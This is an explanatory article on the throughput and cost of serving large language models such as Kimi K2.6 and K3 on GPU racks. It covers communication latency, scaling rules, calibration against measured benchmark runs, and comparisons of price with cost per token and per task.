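When many chips share a layer, each computes part of the result, and they have to combine the parts before the next multiplication. Every exchange adds a fixed delay, called latency, even if it carries a single byte. Erdil counts 6.8 microseconds for starting an exchange, 1.2 microseconds for each additional chip and 4 microseconds for launching the calculation. An ordinary layer needs four exchanges in a row, so K2.6's 61 layers need 244.

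For a 72-GPU rack, with each exchange involving about √72 chips, these figures give 4.8 ms per pass, more than five times the 0.87 ms for reading the weights. The estimate is rough because Erdil took the constants from servers with eight older H100 GPUs, but it is close to the 5 ms that Epoch AI later fitted to measured runs.

**Transfer time** is the amount of data divided by the speed of the links. In K2.6, each token's list of 7,168 numbers goes to eight experts, usually on eight different chips, and eight results come back. At two bytes per number and over 60 layers, that is up to 13.8 MB per token. NVIDIA lists the rack's links at 130 TB/s counting both directions, or 65 TB/s each way, so one token takes about 0.21 microseconds. Multiplying by its active parameters takes only 0.09 microseconds. The transfer time is an upper bound, because placing the experts well reduces the traffic,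 but it shows why Moonshot might have wanted to halve these lists in K3.

Erdil assumes that transfers can't overlap with the rest of the work, then searches many combinations of batch size, number of chips and ways of dividing the work to find the cheapest one for each speed.

### Two scaling rules

Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a shorter post about the paper, uses the paper's model to derive two rules for how fast an operator can serve a dense language model, meaning one without experts. The speed rises with the cube root of the chips' memory bandwidth and falls with the square root of the language model's parameter count.

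We can derive both from a simplified version with short prompts and unlimited link speed. Let N be the number of chips, M the time one chip would need to read all the weights, and a the number of exchanges per pass multiplied by the time for data to hop from one chip to the next. Each exchange involves about √N chips and takes 2(√N − 1) hops, so

time per token = 2a(√N − 1) + M/N

More chips shorten the reading time but lengthen the exchanges. The time is shortest where the two effects cancel out, which calculus puts at

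a/√N = M/N², or N = (M/a)^(2/3)

Putting this N back into the formula, and dropping a small term, gives

shortest time per token ≈ 3 × a^(2/3) × M^(1/3)

Take Llama 3 70B, a dense model from Meta. At 16 bits per weight, one H100 would need 42 ms to read its weights. The model's 80 layers need 320 exchanges at 1 microsecond per hop, so a is 0.32 ms. The model runs fastest on 26 chips, which produce at most 234 tokens per second for one user, and adding more chips slows it down.

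Memory bandwidth appears only in M, which is inversely proportional to it, so doubling the bandwidth divides the time by the cube root of 2 and raises speed by 26%. The hypothetical chip described earlier ran nearly twice as fast with twice the bandwidth because it worked alone and had no data to exchange with other chips. Erdil's evidence for the cube-root rule comes from Groq, whose chips have about 24 times the memory bandwidth of an H100. The fastest Groq services were only two to three times as fast as the fastest Nvidia ones, which is consistent with the cube root of 24, or 2.9.

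The best time per token grows with roughly the square root of the parameter count. M is proportional to the parameter count and contributes an exponent of 1/3. In a well-known family of dense models, the number of layers grew with about the 1/4 power of the parameter count. Since a is proportional to the number of layers, it contributes 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6, and the two exponents add up to 1/2. Google's PaLM models roughly fit this rule. Their best times were 4, 13 and 32 ms per token for 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and scaling up from the smallest model by the square root predicts 11 and 33 ms for the larger two.

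The square-root rule for model size doesn't hold for mixtures of experts. In Erdil's full model, DeepSeek-V3 can reach 215 tokens per second for a single user, while Llama 3 70B, with about a tenth as many parameters, reaches 189. Serving a single user of DeepSeek-V3 requires reading only the active parameters from memory. Applying the rule to the total size of K2.6 or K3 would greatly underestimate their speed.

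### Trading throughput for interactivity

Larger batches raise throughput and lower interactivity, and the table shows by how much for K2.6 with 8k:1k requests. It combines the recalculated times per user with Erdil's latency and the upper bound for transfers. All figures are calculated from published formulas and include chunked prefill but not speculative decoding.

| Users at once | Tokens per second per user, without communication | Tokens per second per user, with communication | Rack throughput, with communication |
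|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,090 | 168 | 17,000 |
| 1,000 | 720 | 123 | 123,000 |
| 5,000 | 168 | 49 | 246,000 |
| 7,700 | 109 | 35 | 269,000 |

Epoch AI treats 35 tokens per second as the slowest speed users will accept, so the last row is about the cheapest service an operator could sell under these assumptions. Serving each user 3.5 times as fast, at 123 tokens per second, halves the throughput and roughly doubles the cost per token. Raising the speed from 123 to 168 tokens per second, a 37% gain, multiplies the cost by seven, because each pass has a fixed latency that remains however few users there are. Pope's rule of thumb for a rack is about 2,000 answers generated at once, each gaining a new token every 15 to 20 ms. That comes to 128,000 tokens per second, which is in the same range.

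Several companies sell a "fast mode". Patel describes one priced at six times the ordinary rate for 2.5 times the speed. On the K2.6 rack, the same speedup, from 35 to 88 tokens per second, would raise the cost per token by only about 45%. The companies may be charging a large margin, or their ordinary service may already run close to the latency limit, where extra speed becomes very expensive. We can't tell which from the price, since their models and batch sizes are secret.

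Speculative decoding improves the whole trade-off between speed and cost per token. Erdil calculates that with an 80% acceptance rate, an operator could serve Llama 3.1 405B at 71 tokens per second instead of 35, for about 12% more per token. Even with weights cut to 8 bits, Erdil's model reproduces the combination of speed and price that the leading host of Llama 3 70B offered only when it includes speculative decoding. This suggests that hosts were already using the technique or something like it.

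### Changing the precision

Epoch AI's 500 GB figure assumes exactly half a byte per parameter, but some of the weights in Moonshot's K2.6 release take more. A copy that matches the official format takes 584 GB (543.6 GiB), according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6 GGUF*. Reading it takes 1.01 ms per pass instead of 0.87 ms. The rack then needs about 17% more users to reach its highest throughput, but that maximum doesn't change.

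The arithmetic speed matters much more. Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6 NVFP4* describes the official release as having 4-bit weights but 16-bit activations, the lists of numbers that the weights multiply. The chips expand each weight to 16 bits before multiplying, so they run at their 16-bit speed, a quarter of the 4-bit speed. Multiplying by the weights then takes 3.2 ms per user instead of 0.8 ms. By the simple rule, throughput levels off at about 280 users and 280,000 tokens per second, a third of the earlier figure.

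Nvidia has published a version of the model that recovers most of this speed by also storing activations at 4 bits. NVIDIA's *Kimi K2.6 NVFP4* reports that, in the company's own tests, this version scores within two points of the official one on all six benchmarks. An operator can come much closer to Epoch AI's figures with it than with Moonshot's files as released.

For the same reason, a newer rack gains less throughput than its headline speed suggests. The GB300 rack does 1,080 PFLOP/s at 4 bits, 50% more than the GB200, but SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* reports that its 8-bit and 16-bit speeds are unchanged. Its memory bandwidth is also the same. With attention at 8 bits, the recalculated maximum throughput rises by 20 to 30%. Epoch AI's worldwide total of 36 billion tokens per second, before calibration, implies a gain of about 50% per rack, which would be right only if attention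 sped up as well.

### Changing the context length

Longer prompts reduce throughput by enlarging the KV cache and adding attention arithmetic in prefill. This arithmetic grows with the square of the prompt length because each prompt token attends to the tokens before it.

K2.6's 64 attention heads each do their own comparisons, so in prefill, attention arithmetic takes as long as multiplying by the weights at a prompt of about 32,000 tokens. Erdil finds that in models with this kind of attention, the arithmetic often becomes the limit at around 10,000 tokens. Pope ignores it on the grounds that it only becomes noticeable at around a million tokens, which doesn't hold for K2.6.

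The following figures come from the simple rule, with perfect overlap and no communication time.

| Request | Arithmetic per user | Cache reads per user | Users at which throughput stops rising | Highest throughput, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8k:1k | 1.2 ms | 0.5 ms | 1,300 | 840,000 |
| 25k:1k | 4.7 ms | 1.6 ms | 280 | 210,000 |
| 128k:1k | 60 ms | 7.8 ms | 17 | 17,000 |
| 128k:1k, 90% of the prompt already cached | 13 ms | 7.8 ms | 170 | 76,000 |

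A prompt 16 times as long cuts the highest throughput by a factor of 50. Epoch AI's more detailed calculation gives an even lower levelling-off point for 25k:1k requests, at 130 users.

The last row matters for coding agents, which repeatedly send nearly the same long prompt. Epoch AI treats each request as a single turn with nothing cached, which makes arithmetic appear to be the limit for long requests. In the same post, it describes long-context software engineering as limited mainly by memory. Caching can explain the difference. If 99% of a 128,000-token prompt is already cached, arithmetic time falls to about 4 ms per user while cache reads still take 7.8 ms, so memory bandwidth becomes the limit at every batch size.

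The attention design determines how severe this limit is. Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, a dense model that stores about 360 kB per token. With 100,000 tokens of context, it reads 36 GB of cache for every token it produces, and with more than seven users the caches take longer to read than the weights. K2.6 stores about a tenth as much per token, so at the same context length its caches take longer to read than its weights only at about 140 users.

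## Checking the calculation against measured runs

Taking the longer of arithmetic time and reading time gives an upper limit on throughput. Real systems fall short of it for reasons that can't be found in the released files. Chips multiply below their listed peak speed, they wait for data from other chips, and the software takes time to launch each calculation. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026), from the blog of SGLang's developers, describes another problem that affects mixture-of-experts models. Tokens don't spread evenly over the experts, so some GPUs get more work and the rest have to wait for the busiest one.

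Measuring the shortfall requires timing actual runs. The timings come from public benchmarks, engineers who rebuild a developer's serving system, and occasionally the developers themselves.

### InferenceX

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX (formerly InferenceMAX), an open-source benchmark of models, chips and serving software. For each combination, it varies the number of simultaneous users and plots throughput against interactivity. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes the aim as tracking the best available trade-off between the two as hardware and software change. The benchmark's second version added GB300 racks and set-ups that run prefill and decode on separate machines. SemiAnalysis considers this separation normal at the leading AI companies.

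SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on MI300X* gives a typical measurement. On 8k:1k requests, AMD's MI300X produces 240 tokens per second per GPU when each user receives 50 tokens per second. These requests have a fixed length and a single turn, whereas InferenceX's AgentX workload uses multi-turn agent sessions. A fixed-length test mainly measures how fast a system reads new text and writes answers, while an agent test also measures how well it stores and retrieves old caches, which matters a great deal for coding.

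Chipmakers and software developers tune their systems for the InferenceX benchmark. LMSYS's *SGLang and NVIDIA Accelerating SemiAnalysis InferenceMAX and GB200 Together* (2025) describes low-level routines that engineers added for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The benchmark results therefore show what a skilled team can get out of a chip, and an ordinary operator may get less.

### Epoch AI's calibration

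Epoch AI checked its formula against 111 InferenceX runs of Kimi K2.5. For each run, it predicted the wait for the first token and the time for each later token, then compared both with the measurements. The uncorrected formula overestimated performance about fivefold on average.

Epoch AI then added three corrections and chose the values that fitted the runs best.

| Correction | Fitted value | What it covers |
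|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic efficiency | 65% | Multiplications that run below the chip's peak speed |
| Bandwidth efficiency | 30% | Slow memory reads, and data passing between GPUs |
| Delay per step | 5 ms | Communication latency, launching calculations, uneven load on the experts |

The fit measured errors as ratios, so predicting twice the real time counted the same as predicting half of it. It minimised the median error, which keeps a few badly configured runs from distorting the result. The corrections are crude because Epoch AI used the same values for all the chips and set-ups in the data. The delay, for instance, is fixed at 5 ms but probably depends on model size and the links between the chips.

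With these corrections, Epoch AI's estimate for a GB200 rack serving K2.6 with 8k:1k requests falls from 640,000 to 400,000 output tokens per second. The estimate falls by a factor of only 1.6, despite the fivefold average error, because the error shrinks as throughput rises. The table shows this for K2.6 by applying the three fitted values to the recalculated times. Its results are calculated, not measured, and include chunked prefill but not speculative decoding.

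| Users at once | Rack throughput, simple rule | Rack throughput, with fitted corrections | Overestimate | Tokens per second per user, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 109,000 | 12,000 | 8.8 times | 124 |
| 1,000 | 720,000 | 104,000 | 6.9 times | 104 |
| 5,000 | 840,000 | 302,000 | 2.8 times | 60 |
| 12,000 | 840,000 | 419,000 | 2.0 times | 35 |

The 5 ms delay takes up most of each step at 100 users but a much smaller share at 12,000. The caches for 12,000 users would take up about 3.6 TB of the rack's 13.4 TB of memory, so a batch of this size would fit.

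For up to 5,000 users, the corrected throughput is within 30% of the earlier estimates that added Erdil's communication times to the simple rule. Those estimates didn't use any of the 111 runs, so the agreement is some evidence that both are roughly right.

The weak point of the 400,000 figure is that it is extrapolated from smaller systems to a full 72-GPU rack. Epoch AI notes that the highest-throughput Kimi runs in InferenceX used far less hardware. A full rack could perform better because it can hold larger batches, or worse because more GPUs have to exchange data.

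Epoch AI applied the same corrections to all the racks it counts as sold by the end of 2025, about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks. The chips in these racks make up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power, measured in FLOP/s. Dividing the totals by 48,000 gives the average per rack.

| Request | All 48,000 racks, output tokens per second | Average per rack | Requests finished per rack per second |
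|---|---|---|---|
| 8k:1k | 20 billion | about 417,000 | 417 |
| 25k:1k | 6 billion | about 125,000 | 125 |
| 128k:1k | 500 million | about 10,400 | 10 |

These totals are based on every rack serving K2.6 at full load all the time, without caching. Under the simple rule, caching 90% of a 128,000-token prompt raised throughput more than fourfold, so a rack that serves coding agents could plausibly produce several times the 10,400 in the table.

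### Rebuilding DeepSeek's serving system

In May 2025 the SGLang team used 12 rented servers, each with eight H100 GPUs, to try to match DeepSeek's reported throughput. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens per second per server for 2,000-token prompts, or about 6,500 and 2,800 per second per GPU.

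The team gave prefill and decode to separate servers so new prompts wouldn't interrupt answers in progress. It spread the experts over all the GPUs in each group and made extra copies of the popular ones, which raised throughput by a factor of 1.49 in prefill and 2.54 in decode. It also split each batch in two, so the GPUs could compute one half while the other half's data moved between servers.

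The team measured the two headline rates separately. In each test, a server did only prefill or only decode, and the team assumed unlimited capacity for the other stage. A 2k:1k request takes 0.038 seconds of server time for prefill and 0.045 seconds for decode. A system doing both would therefore produce about 12,000 output tokens per second per server, or 1,500 per GPU, roughly half the headline decode rate.

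The simple rule fails on the decode test, where it predicts nearly five times the measured speed. Each GPU handled 256 answers at once, with about 2,000 tokens of context each. At the H100's listed speeds, multiplying by the active parameters and computing attention should take about 19 ms per pass, and reading from memory somewhat less. The rule therefore predicts about 13,500 tokens per second per GPU. The measured rate was 2,785, which means each pass took 92 ms.

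Most of the difference comes from traffic between servers. *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), by the German AI company Aleph Alpha, gives a formula for the data that expert layers send and receive. For 256 answers per GPU, the formula gives about 3 GB per pass. When the experts are spread across nine servers, eight-ninths of that data has to leave the server, which takes 54 ms over a 50 GB per second network link even at full speed. Inside a GB200 rack, where each GPU's links carry 900 GB per second, the full 3 GB would take about 3 ms.

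The SGLang result also depends on favourable conditions. With 256 answers per GPU, each user received only about 11 tokens per second, below Epoch AI's minimum of 35, and waited two to five seconds for the first token. The team used statistics from its test data to place the experts. Live traffic changes during the day, so an operator's experts would be less evenly loaded.

A second team got a similar result with different software. vLLM's developers reported about 2,200 tokens per second per GPU for DeepSeek on H200s.

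The SGLang team next tested Blackwell GPUs in the GB200 rack. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (June 2025) reported 7,583 output tokens per second per GPU, again for decode alone with 2,000-token prompts. In September, LMSYS reported 13,386 on the same hardware, a 77% gain. Much of the gain came from lower precision, since the rate was 9,087 at the higher precision of 16-bit attention and 8-bit experts. Prefill reached 26,156 input tokens per second per GPU.

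At that prefill rate, a whole rack doing only prefill would process 1.9 million input tokens per second. For 8k:1k requests, that supports at most 235,000 output tokens per second, even if decode took no time. Epoch AI's figure of 400,000 would require prefill to run at least 1.7 times as fast. Including the measured decode time lowers the SGLang estimate to about 190,000.

K2.6 is a little easier to run than DeepSeek-V3 because it has fewer active parameters and half as many attention heads. The SGLang software was also several months older than Epoch AI's data, and the SGLang estimate leaves out speculative decoding and the overlap of prefill with decode. These differences may explain most of the gap, but nobody has shown that they do. For a GB200 rack serving K2.6 with 8k:1k requests, 200,000 to 400,000 tokens per second seems a safer estimate than 400,000.

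Aleph Alpha built a more detailed model of decode for DeepSeek-V3 and compared it with three systems: its own 32 H100s, SGLang's 72 H100s, and a GB200 system that used 48 of the rack's 72 GPUs. Without corrections, the model overestimated throughput "by a considerable margin". The company then reduced each speed in the model, mostly using published tests of individual components.

| Part of the calculation | Share of peak speed, Aleph Alpha | Share of peak speed, Epoch AI |
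|---|---|---|
| Attention arithmetic | 61% | 65% |
| Expert arithmetic | 70% | 65% |
| Reading from memory | 50% | 30% |
| Data between servers | 80% | included in the 30% |

Aleph Alpha's arithmetic figures include a 10% penalty for the gaps between calculations. They are close to Epoch AI's, although one set comes from component tests and the other from working backwards from whole runs. The memory figures are harder to compare because Aleph Alpha chose its figure of 50% without measuring it. It describes its correction factors as arguably a leading source of error.

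With the corrections, the predictions matched the measurements reasonably well, except with very few or very many users. With 32 users, the real system was faster than predicted because the tokens used fewer different experts than they would if experts were chosen at random. Above 1,024 users, the company's own system ran out of memory for KV caches and had to drop some users' caches, so total throughput stopped rising. The free memory held about 9 million tokens, or 8,900 per user with 1,024 users, and the test used mathematics competition problems, which reasoning models answer at length. A formula that includes only arithmetic and bandwidth would miss this memory limit.

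### DeepSeek's figures for one day

DeepSeek published server and token counts for V3 and R1 for the 24 hours from noon on February 27, 2025, Beijing time. The service used an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800 GPUs each, or 1,814 GPUs, according to DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), a translation of the company's post. It received 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion of them from the cache, and produced 168 billion output tokens. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces these token counts.

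DeepSeek's *open infra index* also gives average rates of 73,700 input and 14,800 output tokens per second per server. At those rates, the daily totals require about 95 servers for input and 131 for output, which add up to almost exactly the 226.75 that DeepSeek reported. The match shows that 14,800 is the average for a decode server in real use, but it doesn't verify the numbers independently, since DeepSeek may have calculated the rates from the totals. Over all 1,814 GPUs, including those doing prefill, the average was about 1,070 output tokens per second per GPU.

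Production was slower than DeepSeek's own test runs, which the SGLang team used as a target. All rates below are for decode alone, on eight-GPU servers.

| System | Earlier tokens in each user's cache | Output tokens per second per server |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang, H100 | 2,000 | 22,282 |
| DeepSeek's test run, H800 | 4,096 | 18,598 |
| SGLang, H100, imitating speculative decoding | 4,000 | 17,373 |
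| DeepSeek's live service, H800 | 4,989 | 14,800 |

The live service decoded at about 80% of the test run's rate, with somewhat longer contexts. The gap was larger for prefill, where a live server processed about 32,200 tokens per second excluding cached tokens, roughly half the test run's 62,713. Uneven prompt lengths and arrival times probably explain some of the difference, though DeepSeek's figures don't separate the causes.

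DeepSeek calculated a cost of $87,072 for the day and a theoretical income of $562,027. The disclosure became famous for the resulting "cost-profit ratio" of 545%, which is profit divided by cost. As a share of income, the profit is about 85%. The cost covers only GPU rental at an assumed $2 per hour, as Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* explains, so it leaves out staff, research and training. The income assumes that DeepSeek sold every token at R1's price. DeepSeek cautioned that its real revenue was "substantially lower", according to ThePrint's *China’s DeepSeek claims theoretical cost-profit ratio of 545% per day*, because V3 was cheaper and only some services charged users. The token counts are better evidence of inference compute than the margin because they don't depend on these assumptions.

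### How much load matters

DeepSeek used 278 servers for inference at its busiest and moved some to research and training at night. If it had kept all 278 on inference all day, its average output per GPU would have been 18% lower. The reduction can be much larger for an operator with fewer users.

Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured how request rate affects cost by sending requests to the same machine at rates from 1 to 200 per second. Each request had 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens. With Mixtral 8x7B, a 47-billion-parameter mixture of experts, on two H100s, a million output tokens cost $15.25 at one request per second and $0.87 at 25. The machine's hourly price stayed the same, so the 17.5-fold fall in cost came entirely from throughput rising from about 250 to about 4,500 tokens per second.

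At one request per second, users ask for only 256 tokens each second, so the machine can't produce more than that however fast it is. At 25 requests per second they ask for 6,400, more than this machine can produce, so it runs at full capacity. Across six combinations of model and precision, the cost per token at one request per second was 17.5 to 36.3 times the cost at full load. On older A100 GPUs, the highest cost was 7.0 to 11.4 times the lowest.

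Patil worked alone, on small models and with synthetic prompts, so the exact factors won't carry over to a trillion-parameter model, but the same arithmetic applies. At Epoch AI's 400,000 tokens per second, keeping one GB200 rack full takes 400 new 8k:1k requests every second. A host that receives 40 per second would use a tenth of the rack's capacity. It could rent fewer GPUs, but then it would lose some of the large batches that make a rack efficient.

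### Signs of a bad estimate

Nobody can test every setting, because a single set-up has trillions of possible combinations of prompt length, answer length and batch size, according to *Meta-Metrics and Best Practices for System-Level Inference Performance Benchmarking* (Salaria, Liu and Gonzalez, 2025). Running them all at 20 seconds each would take a million devices more than five years. Most published figures therefore extrapolate from a few measurements to many cases, and the following signs suggest that a figure extrapolates too far.

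- The estimate leaves out its settings. Salaria and colleagues list the hardware, the model, the prompt and answer lengths, the batch size, how the chips divide the model, and the precision of the weights, activations and KV cache. Without these, nobody can repeat the run.
- It gives throughput but not the speed each user gets. Umans' *Tokenomics, behind the scenes* reports that output per chip for the same model and requests differed about tenfold with the machine and the way its operator ran it.
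- It counts cached input as computed input. DeepSeek's 73,700 input tokens per second per server would overstate prefill speed 2.3 times, because more than half of those tokens came from the cache.
- It measures only part of the job. Salaria and colleagues define throughput without the wait for the first token, which leaves out prefill. That is reasonable for studying decode but too generous for counting the chips that a service needs.
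- It assumes nearly perfect hardware. For models of this kind, an estimate that relies on much more than 70% of a chip's listed FLOP/s needs a measured run to back it up.
- It relies on old runs. SemiAnalysis found that engineers improved the speed of DeepSeek V4 on AMD chips more than 100-fold within 26 days of the model's release. A test from the first week would have said little about the chip.
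- It contains impossible times. The results page for R1 on the MI300X lists a fastest wait for the first token of 0.2 ms. Finishing an 8,000-token prompt in that time would take the 8-bit arithmetic of about eight GB200 racks. A single server could do it in 0.2 seconds, so the page may simply have the wrong unit.

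## From throughput to cost per token and per task

Once we know how many tokens a set of chips produces, we can calculate what each token costs:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the chips ÷ (millions of tokens per hour at full load × utilisation)

SemiAnalysis measured 8,980 tokens per second per GB200 chip on Kimi K2.6, with each user receiving 64 tokens per second. That makes 32.3 million tokens an hour. SemiAnalysis puts the chip's cost at $1.86 an hour, so a million tokens cost about $0.058 at 100% utilisation, meaning that customers use all of the chip's possible output.

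### What the hourly cost includes

The $1.86 comes from SemiAnalysis' July 2026 price survey, which also gives $1.22 for an H200 and $2.31 for a GB300. These are costs of ownership for a hyperscaler, a very large cloud company that buys chips in bulk. They spread the purchase price over the years of use and add running costs such as power and cooling.

The hourly cost of a GPU depends heavily on its assumed lifetime. A hypothetical 72-GPU rack that costs $5 million to buy and $333,000 a year to run would cost $3.17 per GPU per hour if the owner writes it off over three years, and $2.11 over five.

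Companies that rent chips also pay for the owner's profit, and rents move with demand. SemiAnalysis reports that the price of a one-year H100 rental contract has risen 40% from its low in October 2025. A host that bought its H100s before then still has the same costs, while a competitor that rents has to raise its prices or accept a lower margin.

The utilisation term in the formula accounts for idle time, so a chip that is busy half the time produces tokens at twice the cost of one that is always busy. The hourly figure usually excludes the costs of staff, research, training and serving free users.

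### K2.6 at three context lengths

At $2.31 per GPU-hour, a GB300 rack costs $166 an hour. The costs below are that figure divided by Epoch AI's calibrated throughput for K2.6, not measured costs.

| Request | Output tokens per rack-hour | Cost per million output tokens | Cost per million total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8k:1k | 1.5 billion | $0.11 | $0.012 |
| 25k:1k | 450 million | $0.37 | $0.014 |
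| 128k:1k | 37 million | $4.40 | $0.034 |

The third column divides the whole cost, including the cost of reading the prompt, by output tokens alone. The last column divides it by input and output tokens together. From the shortest request to the longest, the cost per output token rises 40-fold, but the cost per total token rises less than threefold, because a 128k:1k request has 129 total tokens for every output token.

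The table assumes full racks and no caching. It also applies the GB300's hourly cost to an average over GB200 and GB300 racks. Weighting the two prices by the number of racks would lower every cost by about 11%.

### Why Moonshot's price is so much higher

Moonshot charges $4 per million output tokens for K2.6 and bills input separately. Epoch AI guesses that the company serves the model close to cost. But that price is 36 times the $0.11 that Epoch AI's own throughput estimate implies for 8k:1k requests.

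Long contexts seem to explain this, since the cost at 128k:1k is about $4.40. But Moonshot also charges for the 128,000 input tokens. We can estimate how much from a footnote in Epoch AI's post, which calculates that $300 buys about 25 million output tokens from K2.6 if requests are 25k:1k and 80% of the input comes from the cache. The customer therefore pays $12 per million output tokens, including $8 for the accompanying input, which averages $0.32 per million input tokens. The next table applies that average to all three lengths.

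| Request | Customer pays per million output tokens, input included | Calculated cost | Price ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8k:1k | $6.60 | $0.11 | about 60 |
| 25k:1k | $12 | $0.37 | about 32 |
| 128k:1k | $45 | $4.40 | about 10 |

Longer contexts narrow the gap between price and cost but don't close it. At long contexts, the true gap is probably wider than calculated, because caching is factored into the prices but not the costs.

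Some of the gap comes from an optimistic throughput estimate. SemiAnalysis measured 8,980 tokens per second per chip, including input. With 8k:1k requests, only a ninth of those tokens are output, or about 72,000 output tokens per second for a rack. The formula with Epoch AI's fitted corrections gives roughly 300,000 at a similar speed per user. If we again assign the whole cost to output, the measured run costs about $0.52 per million output tokens, nearly five times the $0.11.

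Small batches could also raise the cost. In SemiAnalysis' tests, the cost per million total tokens rises from $0.06 at 64 tokens per second per user to $0.33 at 103 and $0.70 at 141. The two higher costs are about $3.00 and $6.30 per million output tokens. This can't explain Moonshot's price, though, because its own service runs at only 35 to 48 tokens per second.

Older chips are a better candidate. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* puts K2.6 on H200s at $0.73 to $0.94 per million total tokens for 8k:1k requests, or $6.60 to $8.50 per million output tokens. A host with those costs would roughly break even at Moonshot's prices. Moonshot can't legally buy Blackwell chips, so it may well rely on older ones.

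DeepSeek's figures count against this explanation. Its published cost for serving V3 and R1 for a day works out to $0.52 per million output tokens, on H800s at $2 an hour. V3 has slightly more active parameters than K2.6. DeepSeek's workload was lighter than 8k:1k, because users sent fewer than four input tokens per output token and many of those were cached. Still, a twelvefold difference suggests that software and scale matter at least as much as the age of the chip.

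Idle capacity could also explain the gap, but utilisation would have to be only 8% to raise the cost from $0.52 to $6.60. Patil's tests show that a lightly used machine can be even more wasteful than that, but DeepSeek used on average 82% of the servers it needed at its busiest. Moonshot's price probably includes a substantial margin over the cost of its chips. It could still be close to the company's total costs, including research, staff and free users.

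### Comparing K3's price with its cost

Moonshot's list price for Kimi K3 is $3 per million input tokens, $0.30 per million cached input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — GB200 NVL72 vs GB300 NVL72 Performance per Dollar* gives a cost of $0.08 per million tokens on a GB300 rack, at 54 tokens per second per user. Subtracting that cost from the output price suggests that Moonshot keeps more than 99% of what it charges for output tokens.

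That subtraction compares $0.08, an average over all tokens, with $15, which applies only to the tokens the model generates. The tests replay coding-agent sessions, in which nearly all the tokens are input and most of the input comes from the cache.

The $0.08 per million must count input as well as output tokens, although the page describes the cost as "normalized by output tokens". At $2.31 per chip-hour, that cost means each chip handles about 8,000 tokens per second. The test had about 64 users at 54 tokens per second, so the whole system produced at most 3,500 output tokens per second. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on MI355X* gives the unit as "total tokens".

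To compare the list price with cost, we have to convert it to the same unit. Suppose an agent sends a 142,000-token prompt, the median in these sessions, and gets a 1,000-token answer. Suppose also that 90% of the prompt is cached, slightly less than Moonshot claims for coding on its own service.

| Part of the request | Tokens | Price per million | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 14,200 | $3.00 | $0.043 |
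| Cached input | 127,800 | $0.30 | $0.038 |
| Output | 1,000 | $15.00 | $0.015 |
| Total | 143,000 | $0.67 on average | $0.096 |

The customer pays $0.67 per million total tokens, about eight times the $0.08 cost. With 99% of the prompt cached, the price falls to $0.43, about five times the cost. Both figures depend on an assumed answer length, but they are far below the 190-fold ratio between $15 and $0.08. Output makes up less than 1% of the tokens in this example and about 16% of the bill.

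The cost is uncertain by a factor of two or more. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — B300 vs GB300 NVL72 performance per dollar* gives $0.058 for the GB300 at 119 tokens per second per user, while the other comparison gives $0.122 at 102, even though slower service normally costs less. SemiAnalysis repeats its tests as serving software improves, so the two pages may show results from different dates.

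Using older chips raises the cost per token much more for K3 than for K2.6. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* puts K3 at $4.85 per million tokens on H200s and at $0.09 to $0.21 on AMD's MI355X, even though the H200 costs less per hour. A host would lose money at $4.85, since customers pay well under $1 for the same mix of tokens. The H200 figure is the same at all three speeds on the page, which suggests it comes from a single, possibly badly tuned run.

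Competition hasn't yet pushed K3's price down to its cost. Plushcap, summarising an analysis by the hosting company DeepInfra, reports that hosts charge $2.80 to $3.00 for input and $14 to $15 for output. The hosts presumably use different chips and software, so similar costs probably don't explain the similar prices. More likely, the hosts started from Moonshot's price.

### From tokens to tasks

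Customers want finished tasks, and models differ in how many tokens they need to complete one. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, runs each model through the nine evaluations of its Intelligence Index and records the cost. The scores and costs below come from *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, and the token counts come from Kylon's *The Real Cost of Kimi K3*.

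| Model | Index score | Cost per task | Output tokens for the whole index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $2.75 | 87 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | $1.04 | about 70 million |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | $0.95 | 130 million |
| GLM-5.2 | 51 | $0.47 | not given |

K3's tokens cost about half as much as Sol's, but K3 wrote nearly twice as many, so its tasks were only 9% cheaper. K3's 130 million output tokens cost $1,950 at $15 per million, or 72% of the $2,691 that Kylon gives for the whole run. Most of the cost here came from long answers, whereas in the coding-agent example most of it came from input.

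A cost per task also has to allow for failures. *Cost-of-Pass*, a paper that adapts a method economists use to measure productive efficiency, defines its measure as the expected cost of producing one correct solution. If every attempt costs the same and succeeds with the same probability, then

cost of a correct solution = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

For example, a model that costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds 25% of the time costs $2.00 per correct solution, while one that costs $1.00 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time costs $1.25. The formula assumes that the user can recognise a wrong answer at no cost, which is realistic for code with good tests but much less so for legal advice.

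By this measure, the paper finds that small models are the most economical for simple calculations and large ones for questions that need a lot of knowledge. Reasoning models are the most economical for hard quantitative problems, even though their tokens cost more.

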